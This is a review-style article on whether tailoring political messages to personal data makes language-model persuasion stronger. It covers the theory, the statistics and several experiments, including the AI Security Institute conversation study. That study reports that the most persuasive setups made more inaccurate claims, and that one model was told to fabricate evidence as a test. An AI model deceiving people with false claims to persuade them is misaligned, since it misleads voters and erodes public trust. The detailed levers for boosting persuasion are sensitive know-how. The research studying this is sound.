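# Political microtargeting with large language models: how much persuasion tailoring adds

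## What microtargeting is and how its added effect is measured

Political microtargeting means fitting a political message to data about the person receiving it, such as age, party, home district or personality. Some writers call it tailoring or personalization. The term "microtargeting" is used loosely. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, for instance, applies it both to campaigns that target specific people by phone number or address and to campaigns that target everyone who shares a religion or a postcode.

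Parties have long sent different messages to different constituencies based on coarse public data. Online advertising made this targeting finer and faster. According to *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025), a sender can now run many versions at once, test similar adverts against each other on a small audience, and replace the weaker ones before reaching the larger audience.

Political microtargeting became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. An app called "This Is Your Digital Life" asked Facebook users questions used to build psychological profiles, and also collected data about their Facebook friends. The firm used the data in its work for the 2016 presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, put the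 number of voters affected at 50 million; other counts run as high as 87 million profiles. The scandal was about how the firm obtained and used the data, and did not establish whether the ads changed any votes. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) points out that observational studies usually cannot identify causes, so records of who saw an ad and how they voted seldom settle the question. Aagaard and Marthedal (2023), in *Political microtargeting*, reviewed 62 articles and found that some either hoped the technique would mobilise voters or warned that it would manipulate them, while others described it as a supplement to campaigning.

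Large language models revived the fear of microtargeting because they can write a new message for each reader in seconds and at very little cost. Until recently, people had to write every version themselves, which limited the number of versions. Hackenburg and Margetts describe a scenario in which someone who may have little money or technical skill connects a model to an existing database of personal data, and the model writes to each person's values and vulnerabilities. The database may not be necessary, since *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) notes that models can infer political preferences from a single tweet. Hackenburg and Margetts have since tested the idea directly with single written messages, and the UK AI Security Institute tested it with conversations in a study published in *Science* in December 2025.

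### Two questions and how experiments answer them

Much of the alarm about microtargeting confuses whether a message persuades at all with whether tailoring it adds anything. Testing the first requires a comparison with no message. Testing the second requires a comparison with a generic message, which is a persuasive message the model writes without any data about its reader. If a tailored message and a generic one each move average opinion by 6 points, the model persuades people, but the personal data contributed nothing.

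Experiments answer both questions by randomly assigning participants to read a tailored message, a generic message, or, in a control group, nothing or something unrelated. A real campaign chooses its audience, so people who saw its ads would differ from people who did not even if the ads had no effect. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, in both measured and unmeasured traits, so any later difference in opinion must come from the messages or from chance.

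Participants then report how far they support the position, which researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 100. A message's persuasive effect is the average support among people who read it minus the average in the control group, in percentage points. The return to tailoring is the persuasive effect of tailored messages minus that of generic ones. The control group's average cancels out in this subtraction, so researchers could estimate the return to tailoring without a control group, but they would not know whether either kind of message had worked. Some studies add a false targeting group, which reads messages tailored to attributes its members do not have, to check that any advantage comes from the fit and not from a side effect of the tailoring instructions.

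Other comparisons can be mistaken for a measure of what tailoring adds. The main results in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* compare ads that match a reader's personality with ads that match it less well. A difference between them can arise because the badly matched ad put people off, so it does not show that a campaign would do better by tailoring than by sending everyone one good message. The study also measured how persuasive people judged the ad to be, rather than whether it changed their opinion, and people may rate a message highly without changing their minds.

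### When tailoring can help

Tailoring can help only if different people respond differently to the same message. Researchers call this treatment effect heterogeneity, and it turns out not to be enough. Write τ(m,x) for the effect of message m on person x. The largest gain that a sender could get from a given set of messages is

G = E_x[max_m τ(m,x)] − max_m E_x[τ(m,x)]

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the highest average effect that any single message has when everyone gets it. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) uses the difference between the two to measure the value of personalization.

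Take an electorate of two equally large groups and a campaign with two messages, A and B.

| Effect in points | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Everyone gets B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Group 1 gets A, group 2 gets B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The best single message is A, at 5 points. Targeting yields 5.5, so G is half a point. If A instead moved the groups by 6 and 5 points and B moved them by 5 and 4, the groups would still respond differently, but A would be the better message for both. The campaign would send A to everyone and get 5.5 points, and knowing which group each person belongs to would add nothing. Tailoring helps only when there is a crossover, meaning that the best message for some people is not the best for others.

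How large a gain to expect depends on three quantities in Shchetkina and Berman's model, which treats each person's responses to A and B as draws from a normal distribution. They are the spread of responses to one message across people (σ), the correlation between a person's response to A and the same person's response to B (ρ), and the gap between the two messages' average effects (Δ). With θ = σ√(2(1 − ρ)), the expected gain is

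θφ(Δ/θ) − Δ[1 − Φ(Δ/θ)]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Some invented numbers give a feel for it. Let σ be 2 points. If responses to A and B are unrelated and the messages are equally good on average, perfect targeting gains 1.1 points. If the people whom A moves are mostly the people whom B moves, with a correlation of 0.9, the gain drops to 0.36. Make one message a single point better on average as well, and 0.06 is left. Two arguments for the same position, by the same model, seem likely to have a high correlation, which is one reason to expect modest returns.

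If the sender knows τ, as assumed so far, G can never fall below zero. But a language model that writes to a profile must predict from it what will move the reader, and a wrong prediction can leave the campaign worse off than if it had sent everyone the same text. Suppose the sender in the table above picks the right message for each person with probability p. The average effect is then 4 + 1.5p, so p must be at least two thirds to match the 5 points of the best single message. The average effect is 4.75 points if the sender chooses by coin flip and 4 if every choice is wrong.

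Models may not guess well. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation of nine language models across 22 US demographic groups in which none accurately represented the groups' actual distributions of opinion. Professionals also struggle. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) examined campaigns' own advertising experiments and found it hard to predict which ads would persuade. Even with real response data, targeting may not help. Shchetkina and Berman cite a marketing study in which machine-learning targeting did between 31% worse and 15% better than the best uniform policy, depending on the data used. In their own analysis of two large trials of text-message reminders for flu shots, targeting improved on the best single text by 4% in one and 18% in the other. The difference came mostly from how much people's responses varied, and the researchers attribute much of this to richer data in the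 more successful trial, including each person's vaccination history.

The formula assumes a fixed set of messages, but a language model can write a unique message for each reader. The model's generic message also may not be the best single message available. The return to tailoring measured in an experiment can therefore be higher or lower than G for any particular set of messages.

### Why a half-point difference takes so many people

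Random assignment removes bias, but one group may still by chance contain more people who already agreed. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

Suppose opinions on the 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a plausible figure for an issue that divides the public. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, the interval around the difference between them extends about 2.2 points either way. That is narrow enough to show that a message with a 6-point effect persuades, but too wide to detect the half-point gain in the table. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true half-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 39,000 people in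 each group. A 5-point difference would take about 400, because detecting a difference one-tenth the size requires 100 times as many people. Asking people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them reduces the number needed. If the earlier answers account for three quarters of the variation, it falls to just under 10,000 per group, still far more than most experiments recruit.

Readers need the confidence interval to interpret "no significant difference." An interval from −2 to +2 points is compatible with tailoring adding nothing, but also with it adding enough that a campaign in a close race would pay for it. Hackenburg and Margetts had 8,587 participants across four conditions, enough to detect differences of several points but not of half a point.

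### What was known before language models

The most extensive evidence on how the effects of campaign ads vary comes from Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed samples of Americans current presidential campaign ads and showed a control group a car insurance ad. They ran 59 experiments on 49 ads, with 34,000 participants. On average, an ad moved people's rating of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the intended direction. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7 (an interval of roughly −0.7 to 2.1), so the vote effect is not distinguishable from zero.

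Coppock and colleagues found that these small averages mostly did not conceal large effects on particular audiences. Democrats, Republicans and Independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside battleground states. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones. Three of four formal tests found no variation beyond chance. The exception was the test of candidate ratings across subgroups, where Democrats responded to pro-Democratic ads (0.106) but not to pro-Republican ones (−0.026). This variation is real but of little use for choosing messages, because a Democratic campaign would not run pro-Republican ads anyway.

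The study's surveys were short and did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, so it lacks the evidence needed to test the Cambridge Analytica story. It also concerned a presidential race about which voters had already heard a great deal. Still, τ varied little from person to person on the traits it did measure, which leaves little room for a large G. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) tested targeting more directly during the 2020 election. Some participants saw one of five anti-Biden ads, chosen at random, and a statistical model based on their responses was used to select ads for other participants. The targeting had no significant effect on average, though it had some effects in specific groups.

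Tailoring can add more on other subjects. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) describes an advertising campaign that strengthened belief in climate change among some people and weakened it among others. Party, ethnicity and age best predicted which way a person moved. Here a sender gains just by not showing the ads to people whose belief they would weaken. The formula treats sending nothing as a message with zero effect.

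The best case for targeting before language models comes from Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. The study had two phases, according to MIT News in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. First, more than 23,000 people watched one of many video ads, or read only basic information, about either the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 or universal basic income. The researchers used the responses to train a model to predict which ad would work on whom. Then they assigned over 5,000 new participants to a control group, a randomly chosen ad, the ad that had done best overall, or an ad chosen for them using the model.

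Targeting on one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. This figure is relative, so if the best single ad had a 2-point effect, targeting would add 1.4 points. Adding attributes, up to four, brought no further benefit. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", referring to the added attributes rather than to targeting in general. The advantage of targeting differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller still in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

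These results are largely compatible with those of Coppock and colleagues. Ads about a policy can make quite different arguments, some of which appeal to one party and repel the other, while most ads about a well-known candidate try to shift opinions that are already firm. The more important difference for language models is that Tappin and colleagues chose among finished ads using an estimate of τ based on thousands of people's reactions. Rand doubts that campaigns can often get such an estimate, because they rarely learn what a voter came to think, whereas a company learns whether a customer bought its product. A language model given only a reader's profile has even less information.

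## Experiments with single written messages

### Tailoring to a demographic profile

Hackenburg and Margetts gave personal profiles to GPT-4, then the best publicly available model. They recruited 8,587 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked each for ten attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. They chose these partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases. In July 2023, their web application sent some of each person's attributes to GPT-4, which immediately wrote a message of about 200 words for that person.

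Each message argued for one of four positions, picked at random. One opposed stronger digital privacy rights, and the others concerned sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy. About 64% of participants read a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their own attributes. Another 16% read a generic message, 10% read a message tailored to attributes they did not have, and 10% read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue.

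The generic message was a serious competitor. In every condition the researchers told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to persuade as strongly as possible. For the tailored messages they added the attributes and told it to use them without letting the reader notice. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were:

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Falsely targeted | Tailored minus generic |
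|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | +1.65 (P = 0.171) |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | −4.65 (P < 0.001) |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | −2.75 (P about 0.04) |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | −0.66 (P = 0.547) |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | −1.37 (P = 0.226) |

In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, the tailored messages moved opinion less on average than the generic ones, though chance could account for the difference. Later papers tend to soften this result. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes them as finding "little gain from customization", which suggests a small positive effect, although their estimate was negative.

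The P value of 0.226 puts the estimate of −1.37 points about 1.21 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is roughly 1.37 ÷ 1.21, or 1.13 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, therefore runs from about −3.6 to +0.9 points. Hackenburg and Margetts do not report this interval, which is an approximation derived here from their published figures. It includes a half-point gain from tailoring but excludes anything close to the 70% advantage that Tappin and colleagues found with video ads. With a generic effect of 6.2 points, a 70% advantage would be more than 4 points.

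The effect of tailoring varied by issue. Tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic message on China and NATO, though only the China result would survive a strict correction for multiple comparisons across the four issues. On digital privacy, tailored messages were more persuasive than the generic one, but messages tailored to the wrong attributes did just as well, so fit to the reader is unlikely to explain the advantage. No message had much effect on support for renewable energy, perhaps because it was already extremely high.

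Giving GPT-4 more attributes did not clearly help either. Each additional attribute was associated with a gain of 0.13 points (P = 0.20). If that trend is real, going from one attribute to nine would add about one point. No single attribute worked better than the others. The researchers also examined six traits to see whether tailoring worked better on some groups, and found a difference only by age. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than younger people. With six traits tested, the age result is tentative and needs to be checked in another study.

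Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. First, the best case for a position may not depend on who is reading it. Second, GPT-4's predictions of what different groups believe may have been wrong, as the evaluation of nine models mentioned earlier would suggest. Third, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which people's ratings shape a model's answers, may push a model towards the most common view in each group. It then writes to all Democrats as if they were the typical Democrat, which can be stereotyped or off-putting. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even the first could make tailored messages less persuasive than untailored ones, rather than equally persuasive, if GPT-4 used an argument that suited the reader instead of its strongest one.

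They also caution that they tested one model with one style of prompt, on a sample that leaned liberal and Democratic, and that the result might be a lower bound on what language models can do with microtargeting. This caveat matters because models have improved enormously since GPT-4. But better models also write better generic messages, so the advantage of tailoring may not grow.

Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in May 2024 with two experiments using GPT-4, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom (1,819). The model argued against each participant's existing view, and people with neutral views were assigned a side. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one written with their demographic details, party and ideology in the prompt. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation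 with the model, which argued directly with one group and used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing, with the other. Control groups had an unrelated experience.

The researchers had predicted that the customized message would beat the generic one and that both conversations would beat the customized message, but neither prediction held. The messages moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for customization, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach. Only about 310 people read each kind of single message in each study, but because the researchers also measured opinions beforehand, they calculated that they could reliably detect a difference between treatments of about 1.5 to 2 points. The direct-argument conversation also drew on participants' backgrounds, so its results cannot show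 what conversation adds without tailoring.

A check by Argyle and colleagues may help explain their null result. They used software to map the messages by similarity of meaning. The full texts of the generic and customized messages formed separate clusters. But when GPT-4o summarized each message's core argument in one sentence, the summaries from the different conditions largely overlapped. The researchers took this as reassurance that they had varied the presentation while holding the argument constant. It also suggests that, with the method of tailoring left open, GPT-4 mostly gave different people the same argument in different words. Responses to the two versions would then be highly correlated, so by the gain formula tailoring could add little.

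### Tailoring to personality and values

The studies most often cited as evidence that tailoring adds persuasion used psychological profiles. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total. Most of the experiments tailored messages to the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and some to moral values such as fairness and loyalty. Of the 33 tests, 30 had results in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

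Most of those tests compared one tailored message with another. In the first experiment, for example, participants saw two iPhone ads written by GPT-3, one for extraverts and one for introverts, and rated on a scale which was more effective. Extraverts tended to favour the extravert ad. This is good evidence that a model can tailor a message to a trait when the prompt only names or describes the trait, but it does not show whether either ad would be more effective than a generic one.

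The political tests had the same limitation, since none included a generic speech or compared readers' views on climate policy with those of a control group. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write speeches for climate action that appealed to different moral values, and liberals gave relatively higher ratings to the speeches about care and fairness. Liberals also said they would donate slightly more to politicians who used those speeches: about $2 more, on a scale up to $100, for each standard deviation of liberalism. In a stricter version, 320 participants each read only one of two speeches. Matching still improved the ratings, but its effect on willingness to donate was small and not significant (P = 0.484).

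Only the last experiment, with 297 people, compared tailored messages with generic ones, and it used consumer ads. ChatGPT wrote each participant an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both aimed at that person's most pronounced trait. In a comparison of the first ad each person saw, the tailored Rome ads scored 0.43 points higher than the generic ones on a seven-point scale, and people who saw them said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the sneakers, neither the rating nor the price differed significantly.

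The Rome result is evidence for tailoring, but the generic ad was a weaker baseline than the one in Hackenburg and Margetts. Its prompt specified only "a short ad", with no instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In the paper's printed examples, the generic ad is also noticeably shorter than the tailored ones, so some of the advantage may come from richer description. A holiday also probably offers more to tailor than a shoe does. Ads for the same trip can emphasize nightlife for one reader and ruins for another, whereas a political campaign has to argue for the same position to every reader.

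Matz and colleagues originally planned to use each person's whole personality profile, but dropped the idea because ChatGPT tended to write a separate sentence for each trait instead of combining them into a single appeal. If GPT-4 handled demographic attributes similarly, that would fit Hackenburg and Margetts's finding that nine attributes worked no better than one.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky tested political ads but considered only one trait, openness to experience. In four British studies, participants each rated ten ads for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Two studies used real Facebook ads, and the other two used Facebook ads that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people high or low in openness. The studies compared better matches with worse ones and included no generic message. For the real ads, each standard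 deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points. The drop was 0.03 points for ChatGPT's ads and 0.01 for GPT-3's, the latter just short of significance (P = 0.057).

The researchers call these effects "rather small" but argue that they add up. They estimate that better matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 who saw the ads. A person counts as persuaded if their rating of an ad passes the midpoint of the scale, which is a much weaker effect than changing a vote. To defend their use of ratings, the researchers cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people judge a message to be and their attitudes or intentions. Ratings therefore account for about a sixth of the variation in those outcomes. For this reason, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a more recent experiment on personalized persuasion by language models, treats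 rated persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that people high in openness gave better ratings to phone ads that GPT-3.5 had written for openness. But ads written for neuroticism did no better among neurotic people, and if anything slightly worse. This study had no generic ad for comparison either.

Telling people that ads are matched to personality has done little to reduce any added appeal. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a warning in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which reports three studies with 1,767 participants, using real Facebook ads and people with especially high or low openness. A popup warned participants that an ad appeared to be written in a style tailored to appeal to them. It lowered ratings on the five-point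 scale by 0.03 to 0.06 points, which the researchers consider practically equivalent to zero. Matz and colleagues had likewise found no significant change when they told participants that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities.

The "persuasive advantage" in Carrella and colleagues' title is again relative to mismatched ads, and is about 0.15 to 0.2 points. The study shows that a warning does little to change how much people like an ad that suits them, but it does not show whether a warning would protect anyone's political opinions.

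### Whether the profiles were too thin

Teeny and Matz responded to Hackenburg and Margetts's null result in a letter to the journal that published it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) address two of the letter's arguments, the first being that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages. This argument has some merit. When asked whom their message would persuade, participants who had read a tailored one were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts agree that the difference is marginal.

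Still, the tailoring was strong enough to make a difference. Falsely targeted messages had half the effect of generic ones (3.12 points against 6.20, P = 0.016), so either the wrong attributes or the instruction to tailor must have changed the text enough to weaken it.

Teeny and Matz also argue that a null result was to be expected because the study used ten "simple sociodemographics", whereas their own research used rich psychological characteristics. Hackenburg and Margetts find this puzzling, because decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender do much to shape people's political attitudes and which messages they are receptive to. They add that campaigns have this information but seldom have a voter's personality scores, and that their study, unlike several cited in the letter, measured attitude change directly in a large randomized experiment. They accept that the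 result is not conclusive and that richer data or more complex methods might still give tailoring an advantage.

Their reply is convincing about what an ordinary campaign could do with the data it holds. It is less convincing about what is possible, because software can estimate personality from data such as Facebook likes, which campaigns may eventually be able to get. Settling the dispute would require an experiment that compares psychologically tailored political messages with strong generic ones and measures opinion afterwards, and neither side had run one.

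*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly implemented personalization. Some newer experiments use tailored messages but don't test the effect of tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, personalizes every text except the neutral control, so it can compare models but cannot isolate the effect of the personal data.

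Teeny has more recently emphasized AI's low cost, describing it in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* as allowing "the industrialization of influence". But a generic message costs no more than a tailored one, so low cost gives a campaign no reason to tailor unless tailoring also works better.

### When money is at stake, and when the profile is wrong

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, avoided the problem of ratings by measuring donations. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six short social media posts from six cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited roughly the opposite person. For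 example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised the least. In the second, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored posts. The gain over generic posts, about a quarter of a cent per post, was statistically significant (P = 0.010) and is one of the few results in this literature in which tailoring changed behaviour. Because the posts competed for the same bonus, the gain may reflect people moving money between charities more than giving more overall.

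The language model may not have contributed much to this gain. The percentages combine human and AI posts, and GPT-4.5's posts were the same ones that had shown no clear gain in the first experiment. The human writers were different. People with academic training in behavioural science, writing for many kinds of reader, were replaced by members of the public writing for people like themselves and competing for a cash prize. Caffier and colleagues think this closer fit between writer and reader probably explains the better result. The statistical test did not find that tailoring helped human posts more than AI posts, so the question remains open. But on the other two measures, ratings and "likes", GPT-4.5's tailored posts did not significantly beat its generic ones in either experiment. In the second, the average ratings were 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

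False tailoring had a clearer effect. GPT-4.5's falsely tailored posts averaged 4.55 in the second experiment, significantly below its generic posts, and the first experiment showed the same pattern. False targeting also did poorly in Hackenburg and Margetts, which together with these results suggests that a wrong profile hurts a language model's message more than a right one helps it. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers who doubt their data to send the generic appeal. However, their false profiles were an extreme case, with nearly every attribute reversed. A campaign's database is more likely to have one or two details wrong about a voter, and these experiments did not measure the effect of such small errors.

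## Experiments with conversations

The sender of a written message can tailor it only to what they already know about the reader. In a conversation, a model can also ask questions and answer objections, so personal data might make more or less difference there. The largest test is a UK AI Security Institute study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025.

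### How the AI Security Institute tested personal data

The researchers ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers report 76,977 participants, but this total counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, wrote down the reasons for the rating, talked with a language model and rated the policy again. The model argued for one of 707 positions, such as reducing immigration or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Most people in the control groups chatted with a model about something non-political, such as dogs or office work. Conversations could last from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes, even though participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

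The 19 models ranged from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, two of the most capable models available in May 2025. In a random half of the persuasive conversations, the researchers used personal data in one or more of three ways. The simplest was to add the person's initial rating and written reasons to the prompt. They also fine-tuned open models, which anyone can download and retrain, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. About half of these included personal data, so the models could learn from successful examples of tailoring.

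The most elaborate method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. The personalized reward model based its predictions on both the conversation so far and the participant's data, which by this stage included age, gender, education, party, ideology, political knowledge, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them.

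Of the language model experiments so far, this one comes closest to the ideal targeting in the gain formula, because its reward model was trained on thousands of people's reactions, as Tappin and colleagues' model was trained on reactions to video ads.

Across all the methods, personal data added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, a relative gain of about 5%. This increase is compatible with Hackenburg and Margetts's result for written messages, where the interval ran from about −3.6 to +0.9 points.

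The supplement breaks the average down into 11 estimates for different groups of models and kinds of post-training. They range from −0.20 points, for commercial models without a reward model in the second experiment, to +0.94, for open models with both fine-tuning and a reward model. This spread is about what chance would produce if the true gain were 0.43 points in every case, so it gives little basis for ranking the methods. Among open models in the second experiment, the gain was about 0.9 points with a reward model and under 0.3 without one. But in the third experiment, which used only commercial models, the gain was larger without a reward model (0.77 points) than with one (0.35). Hackenburg and colleagues stress that no estimate exceeds one point, but several of the intervals extend above that, and the one around +0.94 reaches 1.81.

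All the candidate replies at a given turn came from the same model with the same prompt, so they probably made similar arguments. This may be why personal data helped the reward model so little. The researchers expect that a reward model choosing among replies written with different strategies would do better.

### What added more than personal data

The same experiments measured several other ways of making a model more persuasive:

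| Change | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Reward model, on open models | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| Conversation against static message, GPT-4o | 2.94 (1.45 to 4.43) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |
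| Conversation against static message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65) |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to post-training by OpenAI. They estimate that this difference is larger than the gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power (3.19 points).

Some of the contrasts with personal data are weaker than they appear in the table. The figure for computing power is a trend across all models, and it was not reliable among commercial models alone (+0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). The reward model added only 0.63 points to commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies varied less, and personal data added about half a point to the same kind of model. So a campaign using one of the best commercial models would have gained about as much from putting a few lines of personal data in the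 prompt as from training a reward model on tens of thousands of conversations. Prompting the model for evidence would have helped far more than either.

Argyle and colleagues' smaller experiments did not find this advantage of conversation over a static message, and it may not last. In the first experiment, the researchers asked people about the same policy again a month later. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points, and the effect of its 200-word message from 6.1 to 3.0. The researchers correctly emphasize that a substantial part of the conversation's effect survived, but by then it was almost the same size as the effect of the much shorter message.

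They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, post-training and use of personal data. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 points across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed, the shift was 26.1 points.

### Information density and the loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that most of these gains come from what they call information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims and checked a sample of its counts against those of two professional fact-checkers. In the third experiment, models made about 22 claims per conversation when the prompt asked for evidence and about 4 when it only told them to be as persuasive as they could. Across the study's eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain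 of 0.30 points. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

This is good evidence that informative conversations tend to be persuasive, but the number of claims cannot fully explain why. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation on open models, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32-point gain. In the third experiment, a prompt telling models to emphasize that other people agreed with the policy produced 12 claims per conversation, almost three times as many as the basic prompt, but was 0.9 points less persuasive. And when the prompt asked for evidence, Grok-3 made more claims than GPT-4.5 (35 against 22) but persuaded less (11.8 points against 15.5). The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, which differ in many ways besides the number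 of claims they elicit. The content of the claims and how well they answer the person's doubts presumably matter too.

More claims also meant more false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% of claims scored above 50. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the prompt that asked for evidence and 78% with the other prompts. Overall, the newer version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. On open models, the reward model raised persuasion but lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

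False claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. To test this, the researchers told one open model to make up evidence whenever it would be more persuasive than the truth. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.157). But the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of all the conditions, in which those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with a similar total number of claims.

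### What a model can learn from the replies

Two of the eight prompts told the model to focus on the listener. One used deep canvassing, a door-to-door campaigning method in which the canvasser draws out a person's views before offering arguments. The other used moral reframing, which meant finding out the person's values and presenting the policy as serving them. Both did worse than the basic prompt, deep canvassing by 1.53 points and moral reframing by 0.78. In the third experiment, which had the strongest models, deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt by 3.47 points.

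These results do not support the idea that AI persuades by finding each person's psychological weak spot. But a model that uses its turns to ask questions has fewer left for arguments, and conversations with these two prompts contained about half as many claims as those with the basic prompt. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of adapting to someone from the drawback of making fewer claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that people may not respond to a machine's attempts at empathy as they would to a person's.

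The main result on personal data has a similar limitation. A conversation does not stay generic for long, because the model responds to what the other person says. All the prompts except the basic one included an instruction to remain "flexible enough to respond authentically to the user's specific statements and questions". Within a turn or two, many people must have given the model the same reasons that the personalized prompt supplied at the start. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having data in advance, not the value of adapting to the person, which models could do in both conditions.

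Other research suggests that models do pick up such information. In case studies from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, one model used its partner's remark about being a lab tech to reframe the discussion. Another switched from abstract principles to practical effects after its partner complained about protests blocking traffic. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to estimate the listener's personality during a conversation. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects the replies.

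Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from the small gain that people differ little in how they respond to the same message. That may be right, and Coppock and colleagues' evidence on campaign ads supports it, but the small gain is weaker support than it looks. Even if people differed a lot, data supplied in advance would add little if the models adapted well to what people said during the conversation.

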